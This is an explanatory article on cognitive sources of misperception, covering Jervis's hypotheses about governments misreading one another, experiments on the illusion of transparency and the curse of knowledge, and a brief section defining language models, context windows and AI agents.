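# The Illusion of Transparency and Other Cognitive Sources of Misperception in People and AI Agents

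## Jervis's hypotheses on misperception

The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well others can discern one's thoughts, feelings or intentions. Psychologists have measured it in laboratories, and historians describe something much like it between governments. In related errors, people overestimate how far others' actions concern them, see rivals as more united than they are, and fit new evidence to what they already believe about a rival. All these errors lead to misperception, a false belief about another actor's intentions, knowledge or organisation.

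*Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), a research note by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, offered fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another. One of its examples is a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, which Washington and Berlin were both trying to settle while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that whatever the other side's agents did was official policy. Each could therefore believe that its own goodwill was obvious and that the other side was clearly hostile.

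### Intention, image and misperception

Anyone deciding how to act has to predict how others will act. For Jervis, a state's intentions are how it expects to behave across a wide range of future circumstances. Intentions are seldom detailed plans, and leaders may not know what they would do until they have to act, so an observer is often trying to guess a decision the other side has not yet made. An observer's settled set of beliefs about another actor is called its image of that actor.

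The 1968 article deals mainly with misperceptions of other states' intentions. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) used "misperception" more broadly, to include miscalculating consequences and misjudging how others will react to one's policies. He also distinguished misreading what another government wants from misreading the situation it faces, two mistakes that look alike after the event. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives. Jervis suggested exploring whether they had more often misread its situation, but he didn't pursue the idea.

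Jervis treated the errors at length in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website, one part of the book covers how perception works, including how people assimilate information to what they already believe. Another covers common misperceptions, among them perceived centralisation, overestimating one's own importance as an influence or a target, and believing that the other side understands that one is no threat. These misperceptions correspond closely to hypotheses in the article. The 2017 edition adds a long preface on the psychological research of the intervening forty years. In a public lecture, *Perception and Misperception 40 Years Later*, Jervis (2016) said that researchers knew more but still had no single theory.

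### The hypotheses

The nine hypotheses below bear most directly on the errors described above. The numbers are those of the 1968 article.

| No. | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | Decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. |
| 3 | An established image absorbs contrary information more easily when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once. |
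| 5 | Misunderstanding is likely when the sender of a message has different concerns and information from the receiver. |
| 6 | People who have spent a long time on a plan or decision tend to think that their message about it will be clear to the receiver. |
| 8 | Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. |
| 9 | Actors tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. |
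| 10 | A state tends to take the position of another country's foreign office, its main source of information, for that of the whole government. |
| 11 | Actors overrate their own influence when others do what they want, and put unwelcome behaviour down to the others' internal motives. |
| 12 | Actors who do not try to hide their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately. |

Hypotheses 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12 all involve the fact that people know their own plans, quarrels and contribution to events from the inside and see much less of anyone else's. *Hypotheses on Misperception* appeals to this familiarity several times. For instance, a government sees only the finished product of a rival's deliberations and constructs a rational explanation for it, though its members know such an explanation would never fit their own policies. Hypotheses 1 and 3 instead concern how people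 treat evidence once they have formed an image of the other side, and they would hold even if each side had full access to the other's files.

According to Hypothesis 13, actors find it hard to see that issues vital to them do not matter to others. According to Hypothesis 14, actors overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may be equally consistent with a different one. This problem also applies to theories of misperception. Jervis supported his hypotheses with diplomatic history and psychological experiments, but the historical cases mostly serve as illustrations, and he did not report how many cases contradicted the hypotheses.

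### Overestimated hostility and the spiral of fear

Hypothesis 8 is the broadest on the list and the hardest to check. Jervis bases it on the observation that there "seem to be more cases" of leaders wrongly expecting a major hostile act than of leaders being lulled by an aggressor. He gives several reasons for this. Some parts of a bureaucracy think it is their duty to suspect every other state, leaders feel they are playing safe when they assume the worst, and people who do not see themselves as threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

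Twenty years later, Jervis still held that exaggerating hostility was the more common error. He added that crises, occupations and new weapons attract attention because they are dramatic, while cooperation often looks like nothing happening. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression abroad, and American leaders drew few conclusions from Moscow's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. Observers may also read a partly cooperative act as a threat, as he thought US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did with Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s.

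The opposite error has also had terrible consequences, as when the appeasers of the 1930s misread Hitler. Jervis pointed out that scholars study conflict more often than peaceful relations and know little about how accurate perceptions are when states are on good terms. The evidence makes Hypothesis 8 plausible, but a collection of crises cannot show how often either error occurs in ordinary diplomacy.

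Treating a neighbour with suspicion does not prove that a government holds a mistaken belief, either. Suspicion of a harmless neighbour risks a needless arms race, but trust in a dangerous one may risk far more. Suppose the chance that the neighbour is hostile is one in ten, and that misplaced trust would do twenty times as much harm as misplaced suspicion. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 for trust and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for suspicion, so leaders who arm may have judged the odds correctly. *Hypotheses on Misperception* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that decision-makers would not necessarily serve their own values by correcting for the tendency towards suspicion.

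Suspicion can itself make a neighbour dangerous. In the spiral model, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests, relies on arms and threats to protect itself, and so gives the other grounds for the same belief. Several scholars of the 1960s, including the psychologist Charles Osgood, explained the Cold War this way. Jervis objected that their conclusion came largely from the premise that the Soviet Union was basically a defensive power afraid of the West, and that they offered little or no evidence for it. The advocates of deterrence, who wanted firmness, disagreed with them more about Soviet intentions than about how international politics works. In his memoir *How I Got Here* (2020), Jervis recalled that he had begun with a strong bias towards deterrence and had grown more sympathetic to the spiral model as he studied the cases.

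Rising hostility alone does not show that such a spiral is at work. Tension between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, and misperceptions were common, but Jervis argued that the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict between Japan, which would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States, which would rather fight than accept that dominance. He also wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that it is hard to find even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully grasp each other's views. If misperception is that common, finding it before a war does little to explain the war.

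### Why a wrong belief need not be a biased one

Jervis warned against being too quick to call an error a cognitive distortion. In his example, an observer using one eye can get the same retinal pattern from a nearby golf ball, a baseball further off or a basketball further still. Without other clues, the observer cannot tell which ball it is, and nobody would call a wrong guess a distortion. Such ambiguity is rare in vision but common in international politics, where clues to anyone's intentions are mixed with noise and deliberate deception.

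An observer's prior beliefs determine much of what he concludes, often reasonably. Someone who already has reason to think the Soviet Union aggressive can logically distrust any person or proposal it praises, though Osgood had treated this distrust among Westerners as a symptom of irrational consistency. Decision-makers also often reject awkward information consciously and give reasons for doing so, which makes it difficult to separate perception from judgement.

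Jervis's comparison of Churchill with Chamberlain is hard to reconcile with the view that errors come from faulty thinking. On his account, Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence into his hypothesis just as Chamberlain did, rather than weighing each Nazi action with an open mind, and he happened to be right. At the time of a decision, the view that later proves wrong may have as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or more. Jervis later explicitly distinguished between judging a perception by its outcome (whether it matched what turned out to be true) and by its process (whether the inference was reasonable given the information available). These two standards often lead to different judgments.

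Jervis also cautioned that states are not individuals, and that the findings of psychology apply to organisations "only with great care". A government's policy may result from internal bargaining, misunderstanding or disobedience, and match nobody's beliefs. Leaders may voice fewer doubts than they have. Different offices hold different information, so there may be several answers to what "Washington" believed. An experiment on students can show that individuals make an error, but whether a cabinet makes it too depends on how its members combine their views, which might cancel the error or make it worse. Jervis's hypotheses don't resolve this difficulty, since most of them refer to "actors" without distinguishing people from states.

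### Expectation and wishful thinking

Jervis suspected that leaders make bad forecasts out of wishful thinking, or seeing what they would like to be true, less often than most people suppose. Wishful thinking is easy to confuse with an error of expectation, in which a person sees what his theory leads him to expect, because the two so often lead to the same conclusion. In April 1961, when the United States backed the failed Bay of Pigs landing, it misjudged the political climate in Cuba. That looks like wishful thinking, but American officials also held a theory that Communist governments are unpopular, which would have produced the same mistake by itself.

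We can separate the effects of hope and expectation only in cases where the two diverge. During the Vietnam War, American leaders would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they expected the opposite and read ambiguous evidence that way. Jervis concluded that expectations seem to matter more when the two clash. A few cases give this conclusion only limited support, and he allowed an exception for the appeasers, whose desires did shape how they saw Hitler to the extent that fear of war influenced their view of him.

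Jervis later gave motives a larger role. In 1988 he suggested that leaders who see no diplomatic way out and expect their military position to worsen may exaggerate the chance of immediate victory because doing so lets them escape an intolerable dilemma. By the 2016 lecture, he considered emotions and needs, both psychological and political, "key" alongside the theories that people bring to the evidence.

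### What makes an error a bias

To show that judgements are biased and not just mistaken, a researcher needs a standard of accuracy (an independent way to know the right answer) and evidence that the errors lean systematically in one direction. If each error is the judgement minus the true value, the average error over many cases measures the bias. Errors that scatter evenly around the truth are noise, and they average out near zero however large they are individually.

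The historical record rarely shows whether a perception was accurate. In 1968 Jervis wrote, following the historian George Monger, that permanent officials in the British Foreign Office had overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. In 1988 he wrote that nobody could yet be sure whether the British had read German intentions correctly. Until that is settled, the officials' suspicion is not evidence for or against Hypothesis 8. Forecasts are also hard to judge. If a leader thinks an attack is 90 per cent likely and none comes, that does not show the leader was wrong; only a long run of such judgements could show an error. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ask a speaker how many listeners will guess her meaning and then count how many do. This is a much better test of the error, although the setting is less like the one in which political leaders make decisions.

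### Language models, context windows and agents

Findings about individuals may not hold for states, and the same caution applies to software. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adding it to what is already there. Developers also train it further to give useful answers. Because people wrote much of the training text, a model may reproduce human errors of judgement. It may also make different errors with similar results.

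The context window is the text available to a language model when it produces its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has supplied. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from, so it cannot use a fact that is obvious to the user but missing from both.

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools or messages, for example by searching files, running code or writing to another agent. Surrounding software carries out each action and adds the result to the model's context window, and the model then produces the next step. Two agents working on the same job can therefore have quite different text in their context windows, and Hypothesis 5 predicts misunderstanding under that condition.

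## Overestimating how visible one's thoughts and feelings are

Jervis's twelfth hypothesis was about actors who hide nothing and assume that others read them correctly. Social psychologists have found a similar error in people who are trying hard to hide something. They measure it by comparing how many observers a person expects to see through her with how many actually do.

Some observers would identify her secret by luck, so the number who do so does not by itself show how much she gave away. Suppose she expects 50 per cent of observers to identify it, 30 per cent do, and random guessing would produce 20 per cent. Her behaviour raised their accuracy 10 percentage points above chance, while she expected a rise of 30.

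### Liars, tasters and bystanders

The standard evidence comes from three sets of experiments that Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec reported in *The illusion of transparency* (1998). In the experiments on lying, participants read questions aloud from index cards and answered them truthfully or falsely, as instructed by a label only the speaker could see. According to the encyclopaedia article *Thomas Gilovich*, half the liars thought they had been caught. Liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies in all three versions.

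People are poor at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 judges who had tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. They judged 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truthful statements to be deceptive, so lying raised the rate of disbelief by only 8 points. In a simple lie-or-truth judgement, then, a liar who expects half her audience to suspect her is roughly right about the number. But she is wrong if she thinks her lie gave her away, since many of them would have suspected her even if she had told the truth.

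*The effect of display rules on illusion of transparency in children* (Benedetti, Dawson and colleagues, 2009) describes the disgust experiments, in which 25 undergraduates each sipped fifteen drinks, five of them unpleasant, while trying to keep a neutral face. After each sip, the taster wrote down how many observers they expected to identify the taste correctly. Ten observers then watched the videotapes and tried to pick out the unpleasant drinks. For those drinks, the tasters predicted that an average of 4.91 observers would be right, but only 3.56 were, so the prediction was more than a third too high.

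Benedetti and colleagues do not state the chance level, which depends on how the observers had to choose. An observer who picked five of the fifteen drinks at random would include any given unpleasant one a third of the time, so about 3.3 observers in ten would be right by chance. If the observers instead had to find one unpleasant drink in each group of five, chance would give two in ten. The tasters' faces revealed almost nothing in the first case and a fair amount in the second, but in both cases the tasters overestimated how much their faces revealed.

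The same participants showed no illusion when they sipped the pleasant drinks, and speakers in the lying experiments showed none when they told the truth. This suggests that the illusion occurs only when people have a strong feeling or a secret. But the result for the pleasant drinks is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten of the fifteen drinks were pleasant. An observer who saw a blank face could guess "pleasant" and usually be right, which left the tasters less room to overestimate the observers' accuracy.

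The last pair of experiments dealt with emergencies. People are less likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present, which is called the bystander effect. Someone who isn't sure whether an emergency is under way often stays outwardly calm and watches how others react, so if everyone does this, they all see calm faces. An illusion of transparency would make this worse, because each bystander would think her own alarm was obvious and conclude that the others, who look calm, really are calm. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec found that people's alarm was less apparent to observers than they thought, and that people also overrated their own ability to read others' expressions. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the illusion stops people from helping. Bystanders may also hold back because they assume someone else will help.

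### Anchoring on one's own experience

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec attributed the illusion to anchoring and adjustment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1974. To judge how disgusted she looks, a taster starts from how disgusted she feels. She knows that observers cannot taste the drink, so she lowers her estimate, but not by enough.

On this account, a person starts from how obvious her feeling seems from the inside (*A*) and moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the share of observers who really detect it (*T*). Her prediction is *A* − *k*(*A* − *T*), and her error is (1 − *k*)(*A* − *T*). If the feeling seems 90 per cent obvious, 40 per cent of observers detect it, and she covers 70 per cent of the distance, she predicts 55 per cent, which is 15 points too high. Nobody can observe *A* directly, and some pair of values for *A* and *k* will fit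 almost any overestimate. Researchers can therefore test the account mainly through its predictions about when the error should grow or shrink.

The overestimate should shrink when a feeling does show, because *A* and *T* are close together. Benedetti and colleagues gave 25 children, from kindergarten to third grade, three sweet drinks and two that contained baking soda, and asked them to keep a neutral face. The children and two undergraduate observers rated each expression from 1 ("very yucky face") to 5 ("very yummy face"). For the unpleasant drinks, the two sets of ratings differed by only 0.03 of a point on average. The children could not hide their disgust, and they knew how they looked. For the pleasant drinks, the children rated their faces at 3.44, while the observers rated them at 3.01, almost exactly neutral.

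The result for the unpleasant drinks fits the formula. The result for the pleasant ones fits less easily, because it is unclear why the taste of a sweet drink would mislead children but not undergraduates. The measures also differed. In one study participants rated their own expressions, and in the other they predicted how many people would guess a taste.

If the anchoring account is right, the error should also grow as the feeling gets stronger. Brown and Stopa (2007), as summarised by Benedetti and colleagues, compared a task that experts would evaluate with one that a coder would only check for certain events. The illusion was no larger when people expected expert evaluation, and Brown and Stopa suggested that it behaves more like a stable personality trait. If the prospect of expert evaluation did make people more anxious, this result counts against the anchoring account.

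The review *The Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency* (Gilovich and Savitsky, 1999) traced both errors to anchoring on one's own experience. The spotlight effect is overestimating how much others notice one's actions and appearance. *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment* (Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky, 2000) tested the anchoring explanation on this effect and found support for it.

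Observers' poor reading of faces lowers the actual detection rate, but it doesn't explain why tasters fail to expect this. A more serious alternative explanation is that people overrate everyone's ability to read faces and spot lies, whoever is being observed. In a later experiment, participants read true and false memories aloud to an audience. They overestimated both how many listeners would take them for the liar and how many would correctly identify the liar. A general belief that lies are easy to spot would produce both errors. It would also explain why participants in the emergency experiments overrated their own reading of other people's faces. To separate this belief from anchoring, an experimenter needs to get the same prediction from someone who knows the secret but does not have the feeling.

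### Negotiators who hide or share their preferences

Negotiators have to judge how much they have revealed, and misjudging it can hurt their results. In the first study in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations* (Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec, 2003), 24 Cornell undergraduates who did not know one another negotiated in pairs. Each student played the provost of a university campus, and each pair had to divide eight social psychologists between their two campuses. A confidential report gave each psychologist a value between +5 and −5 points for that student's campus, and students with more points had a better chance of winning a prize. The experimenters told the students to conceal their reports.

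After about five minutes, and again at the end, each student estimated how likely her partner was to correctly name her most and least valuable psychologists. The partner then had to name them, with a 12.5 per cent chance of being right by luck. The early estimates were close to the partners' actual accuracy. Students predicted 69 per cent for the most valuable psychologist, and 71 per cent of partners were right. They predicted 58 per cent for the least valuable, and 50 per cent were right. Neither difference was statistically reliable. By the end, students predicted 72 per cent for the most valuable and 76 per cent for the least valuable, but only 58 and 63 per cent of partners were right. These overestimates, of 14 and 13 points, were both statistically reliable.

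Partners guessed far better than chance, but not necessarily because students leaked their preferences. The two sides' values correlated at 0.79, so a student could guess much of her partner's report from her own. Students' estimates for the most valuable psychologist hardly moved during the negotiation, and the gap opened because partners became less accurate, so accumulating leaks alone don't explain why the illusion grew. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people discuss their top choices first, when these are easy to spot, and that later trade-offs make them harder to identify.

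In many real negotiations, people want the other side to know their priorities. Van Boven and colleagues studied this case with Harborco, a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a new seaport. Their 240 participants were MBA students at Cornell and Northwestern who had already done many exercises in which failing to convey information led to poor settlements. To check that players mostly try to share information in this game, the experimenters asked 22 other students who had just played it, and all of them reported sharing information more than hiding it.

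One student in each group represented Harborco, the investors who wanted to build the port. The negotiation covered five issues. A subsidised loan mattered most to Harborco, followed by compensation for rival ports. The Harborco negotiator estimated how many of the other five negotiators would correctly identify where each issue ranked in importance to her. If they guessed at random, one of the five would be correct on average.

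After the first vote, the Harborco negotiators overestimated how many of the others knew where Harborco ranked its three middle issues, but they did not overestimate this for the most and least important issues. After the final vote, they overestimated it for the four most important issues. They also overestimated it for the least important issue, but that gap could have been chance (p = 0.14). These students were trying to be understood, and they still overestimated how well they had succeeded. Jervis's sixth hypothesis describes something similar in people who have worked on a plan for a long time, although the students had only about an hour and a half.

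Van Boven and colleagues also described how the illusion could damage a negotiation. Leigh Thompson had earlier found that negotiators who reveal their priorities do better than those who don't when the two sides have different priorities. But a negotiator who thinks she has already revealed too much may hold back. If she also thinks her partner is being less open than she is, she may hold back further, and the partner may do the same. The three experiments measured what people thought they had revealed, but did not test this sequence or establish whether the mistake made their settlements worse.

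### The illusion of transparency and the curse of knowledge

A negotiator who overestimates what her partner knows may be showing the curse of knowledge rather than the illusion of transparency. In the curse of knowledge, people let what they know distort their estimate of what a less informed person knows. Someone who taps out a tune, for instance, may expect a listener to recognise it because she knows which tune it is. This can happen with any piece of information, whereas the illusion of transparency, as Van Boven and colleagues use the term, involves a sense that one's feelings have leaked out, through a blush or an averted glance.

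Their third experiment was meant to separate the two. Twelve pairs of Northwestern undergraduates negotiated over fifteen psychologists, with the seller trying to move some of them to the buyer's campus. Each student earned or lost 25 cents per point. Afterwards, the students estimated how likely their partners were to identify the most and least important psychologists on their side in each of three subdisciplines. A partner guessing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

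Another twelve pairs of students served as observers. Each observer read one negotiator's confidential instructions, watched a video of that person's negotiation, and made the same estimates on that person's behalf. The observers therefore knew the negotiators' preferences but had never felt the wish to hide them.

| What the partner had to identify | Negotiators' estimate | Observers' estimate | Actual |
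|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's most important | 70% | 53% | 50% |
| Seller's most important | 59% | 51% | 39% |
| Buyer's least important | 62% | 56% | 58% |
| Seller's least important | 68% | 63% | 42% |

Negotiators gave higher estimates than observers in every row. Averaged over the four rows, negotiators predicted 64 per cent, observers predicted 56 per cent, and partners were right 47 per cent of the time. On these averages, about 9 of the negotiators' 17 points of overestimation would have come from knowing the preferences, and about 8 from something that only the negotiators had. The difference between negotiators and observers was statistically reliable. But the split differed by role, as observers matched to sellers overestimated by a wide margin, while those matched to buyers were close to the truth.

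A rival explanation is that people overrate everyone's ability to read others. Observers in the experiment should hold that belief as strongly as negotiators do, so it cannot explain the difference between them. It could, however, explain some of the overestimation that the two groups share, which Van Boven and colleagues attribute to the curse of knowledge.

It is less clear that leaking feelings explain the rest. Unlike the observers, the negotiators also had money at stake and remembered what they had meant by each remark. Van Boven and colleagues allowed that the illusion might be a special case of the curse of knowledge, in which the knowledge is unusually detailed and emotional. The experiment is good evidence that being the negotiator adds to the error, but with twelve pairs in each condition, it gives only a rough idea of how much.

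Other experiments suggest that knowledge alone plays a larger role. Vorauer and Claude (1998) asked people in a joint problem-solving exercise how easily others could discern their general goals, such as being fair or being assertive. Participants overestimated how easily others could do this, and observers who had merely learned what the goals were overestimated it by the same amount. Van Boven and colleagues replied that the participants had only exchanged notes with an invented partner, so they had no face-to-face contact in which their feelings could seem to show.

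In one experiment by Holder and Hawkins (2007), tasters let their faces react naturally to a disgusting drink, and in another they tried to conceal their reactions. Tasters overestimated the percentage of observers who could identify the disgusting drink. The results suggested that this was partly because tasters failed to set aside their own knowledge of which drink it was, an error known as the curse of knowledge. The same error may therefore explain part of the overestimate in the 1998 drink experiment.

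### How general the illusion is

Studies have found this illusion with several kinds of feeling. In a 1997 dissertation cited by Van Boven and colleagues, Savitsky found that people who tried to convey emotions through facial expressions alone overestimated how well observers could recognise them. Savitsky and Gilovich later found that public speakers thought they looked more nervous than observers judged them to be. Much of this work comes from one small group of collaborators, which adds to the value of the replication by Holder and Hawkins, who also found that women were worse than men at hiding disgust but no more prone to the illusion. If so, the women must have expected more observers to detect their disgust than the men did, which suggests that people have some idea of how expressive they are.

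Although people overestimate on average how visible their feelings are, some underestimate it. Barr and Kleck (1995) filmed participants and compared their ratings of their own expressiveness with judges' ratings. Benedetti and colleagues report that in 50 per cent of cases the judges saw less emotion than the participant had claimed, and in 13 per cent they saw more. The anchoring account allows for such underestimates, because a person may show irritation that she barely notices in herself, which makes her own experience too low a starting point.

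Knowing the other person could make the overestimate larger or smaller. Friends may read a face better than strangers do, but people may also expect their friends to read them better. In the negotiation experiments, the undergraduates had never met and the MBA students were taking courses together. Both groups overestimated how transparent they were, but they differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of acquaintance.

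The evidence also comes from a narrow range of cultures. The negotiators were students at two American universities, and the children in the drink experiment were all white pupils at one private school. Social groups differ in their norms about when and how to show emotion, which psychologists call display rules. People who grow up with stricter rules may show less, but they may also expect others to notice less. The size of the illusion depends on the gap between what people show and what they expect others to notice, so it could be larger or smaller in a reserved culture than in an expressive one.

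## Misjudging what others know

The curse of knowledge probably led the observers in the negotiation experiments to overestimate what the partners knew. Economists are particularly interested in this error because their models usually assume that someone with private information, such as a seller who knows a car's defects, can work out what a person without it will think.

### A formula for the curse of knowledge

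Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, proposed a way to measure the error. An informed person tries to predict the forecast of someone who knows less. Call her own forecast *F₁* and the other person's actual forecast *F₀*. In this notation, their formula is:

estimate = *w* × *F₁* + (1 − *w*) × *F₀*

The weight *w* measures the curse of knowledge. If *w* is 0, she ignores everything only she knows and predicts the other forecast correctly. If *w* is 1, she acts as if everyone knew what she knows.

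Suppose an analyst knows that a company earned $4.00 a share last year, while people who have seen only the older accounts forecast $3.00. With a *w* of 0.3, she expects them to say 0.3 × 4.00 + 0.7 × 3.00 = $3.30. An experimenter can also calculate *w* from the analyst's guess. The guess is 30 cents above the others' forecast, and the actual earnings are a dollar above it, so *w* is 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.3.

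Zero is the right standard because of the law of iterated expectations, a rule in probability theory. If you know everything another forecaster knows and more, your extra information should not change your estimate of what she will say.

The formula has the same form as the anchoring formula for the illusion of transparency, with *w* in place of 1 − *k*, but here an experimenter can measure both values that go into it. The formula doesn't explain how the error arises. People might start from what they know and adjust too little, or their knowledge might change which clues look important.

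### Trading on other people's forecasts

Camerer and colleagues asked 51 students at the Wharton School to predict the 1980 earnings of eight little-known companies. The students read a report on each company, with its results up to 1979 and an analyst's comments on its prospects. Two months later, two groups of nine other students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the 51 students' average prediction. The actual earnings had no effect on what an asset was worth, so a trader who let them influence her price stood to lose money.

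For each company, the students traded in two four-minute periods. Prices settled between the first group's prediction and the actual earnings, and the data clearly ruled out both a *w* of 0 and a *w* of 1.

Camerer and colleagues tested the effect of trading by giving the same guessing task to 32 MBA students at the University of Chicago who did not trade. These students could earn a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent of the right answer. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but this made no detectable difference. The traders' final estimates were about half as biased as the non-traders'.

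"About half" is a rough figure, since the reduction was statistically reliable for only three of the eight companies. The two sets of students also attended different universities, and the traders earned only 25 cents for an accurate guess. Changes in the traders' own estimates are better evidence that trading helped. Of the 131 clear moves towards or away from the actual earnings, 83 reduced the bias.

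Less biased traders may have corrected the others by trading more. Excluding the median trader, about 56 per cent of bids, offers and acceptances came from traders less biased than the median. After the experiment, traders could also predict fairly well how their accuracy ranked. Camerer and colleagues concluded that less biased traders acted more often, but the effect was small.

Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 Chicago students who did not know the 1980 earnings to guess the first group's predictions. Their guesses scattered around the right answers, with no bias in either direction. People could therefore do the task without knowing the earnings, and knowing them biased the traders' guesses. This weakens a possible defence of the traders, which is that someone unsure what readers would make of a report could reasonably treat the actual earnings as a clue, since readers' forecasts presumably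 bear some relation to the truth.

Camerer and colleagues used one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, to illustrate how this might happen, though they did not test the explanation. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had cost it about 30 cents a share that year and would cost less in 1980. It earned $3.66 in 1980. The remark about the acquisition stands out mainly because it explains that result, which the first group had not seen. Someone who knows the result may therefore think that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back and predicted about $3.67.

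The curse of knowledge can benefit the people who know less. A seller who assumes that buyers can sense a car's hidden faults may ask less than they would have paid. Prices then come closer to what they would be if everyone had the same information.

People make a similar error about their own past. Once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975. This hindsight bias can lead disaster investigators to blame officials for missing signs that were much less clear beforehand.

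### Tapped tunes and ambiguous sentences

People who send a message know what they mean by it, but the receiver has to work it out. *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (Newton, 1990), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, is the best-known demonstration. Tappers chose from 25 familiar songs and tapped out the rhythm, and listeners tried to name the song. By the figures usually quoted, tappers expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised 2.5 per cent. Tappers can hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocks.

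Newton's experiment is an extreme case because tapping removes the melody and words, which are most of what makes a song recognisable. She also never published it outside her dissertation, so most people who cite it know it second-hand.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", in which either person could be cycling. A picture showed the speaker which meaning to convey. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72 per cent of the time, but listeners had understood them only 61 per cent of the time.

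Speakers were much more likely to overestimate their success than to underestimate it. They thought they had succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but thought they had failed in only 12 per cent of the cases where the listener had understood. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers overestimated their success even after the experimenters had warned them, because they thought their intonation had conveyed the meaning. They did so more often when the structure of the sentence was ambiguous than when a single word had two meanings. They seem to have realised that intonation cannot show which meaning of a word they intend.

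Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers, who knew what the speaker meant but did not have to say it. On average, the overhearers estimated that listeners understood 56 per cent of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. This was slightly below the real rate, which suggests that knowing the meaning is not enough to make people overestimate how often listeners understand. Keysar suggested that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they pick the numbers themselves.

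Just learning what a phrase means can make that meaning seem easier for others to guess. Keysar and Bly (1995) taught people the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high", telling one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought a listener who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning that group had learned. Nobody in this experiment was trying to communicate, so an illusion of control cannot explain the result.

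Experiments with informed observers differ in how much of the error they trace to knowledge. Observers made as large an error as participants in Vorauer and Claude's study and about half as large an error in the negotiation study, but Keysar and Henly's overhearers showed no systematic overestimate. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this variation. An overhearer can notice that a speaker's intonation has failed to make the meaning clear, whereas someone learning an idiom has no failed attempt to observe.

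### Tone in e-mail

Written messages lack intonation. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reported five experiments on whether people take this into account. In one comparison, participants sent sarcastic and serious statements to a partner by e-mail or by voice. They expected the partner to identify the tone about 78 per cent of the time in both cases. Partners who heard the statements were right about three-quarters of the time, but those who read them were right only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

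The senders knew that an e-mail has no sound. Kruger and colleagues argued that a writer nevertheless "hears" her own sentence in the tone she intends. If she types "Great, another meeting" as a complaint, it still sounds sarcastic to her when she rereads it. Because she hears this tone, which the reader can't, the message seems as clear to her as if she had spoken it.

These results also show that the formula's weight, *w*, describes a person in a particular situation, so a value from one medium may be badly wrong for another. Suppose the intended tone is 100 per cent clear to the sender, so that *F₁* is 100. For voice messages, *w* is then between 0.1 and 0.2. If the same weight applied to e-mail, senders would have predicted between 60 and 65 per cent, but they predicted 78, which requires a *w* of 0.5.

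The same assumption gives a rough way to compare the three communication studies.

| Study | Predicted success | Actual success | Overestimate | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, tapped tunes | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5 points | 0.49 |
| Keysar and Henly, ambiguous sentences | 72% | 61% | 11 points | 0.28 |
| Kruger and colleagues, tone in e-mail | 78% | 56% | 22 points | 0.50 |

Newton's tappers overestimated by more than twice as many points as the e-mail senders, but the two weights are almost the same. Much of the gap in the tapping study therefore reflects how little a listener can learn from taps. The weights also include everything else that makes senders overconfident, such as any illusion of control, so they probably overstate the effect of knowledge alone.

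The error may do less harm in everyday correspondence than these figures suggest. A reader often knows the writer and the background to the message. She can also ask what it meant, though she will do so only if she suspects she has misunderstood.

### Friends, colleagues and related languages

People often assume that they communicate better with friends than with strangers. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) proposed that closeness can make people overestimate how well they communicate. In one experiment, participants followed directions from a friend or a stranger who could not see some of the objects in front of the participant. Those directed by a friend were more likely to look at or reach for an object the friend could not see. In two other experiments, people tried to convey a meaning with an ambiguous phrase, and they overestimated their success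 more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger.

Savitsky and colleagues argued that people keep track of a stranger's different point of view because they know they have to, but make less effort to do so with someone close. Friends may still understand each other better than strangers do, but they overestimate how much better.

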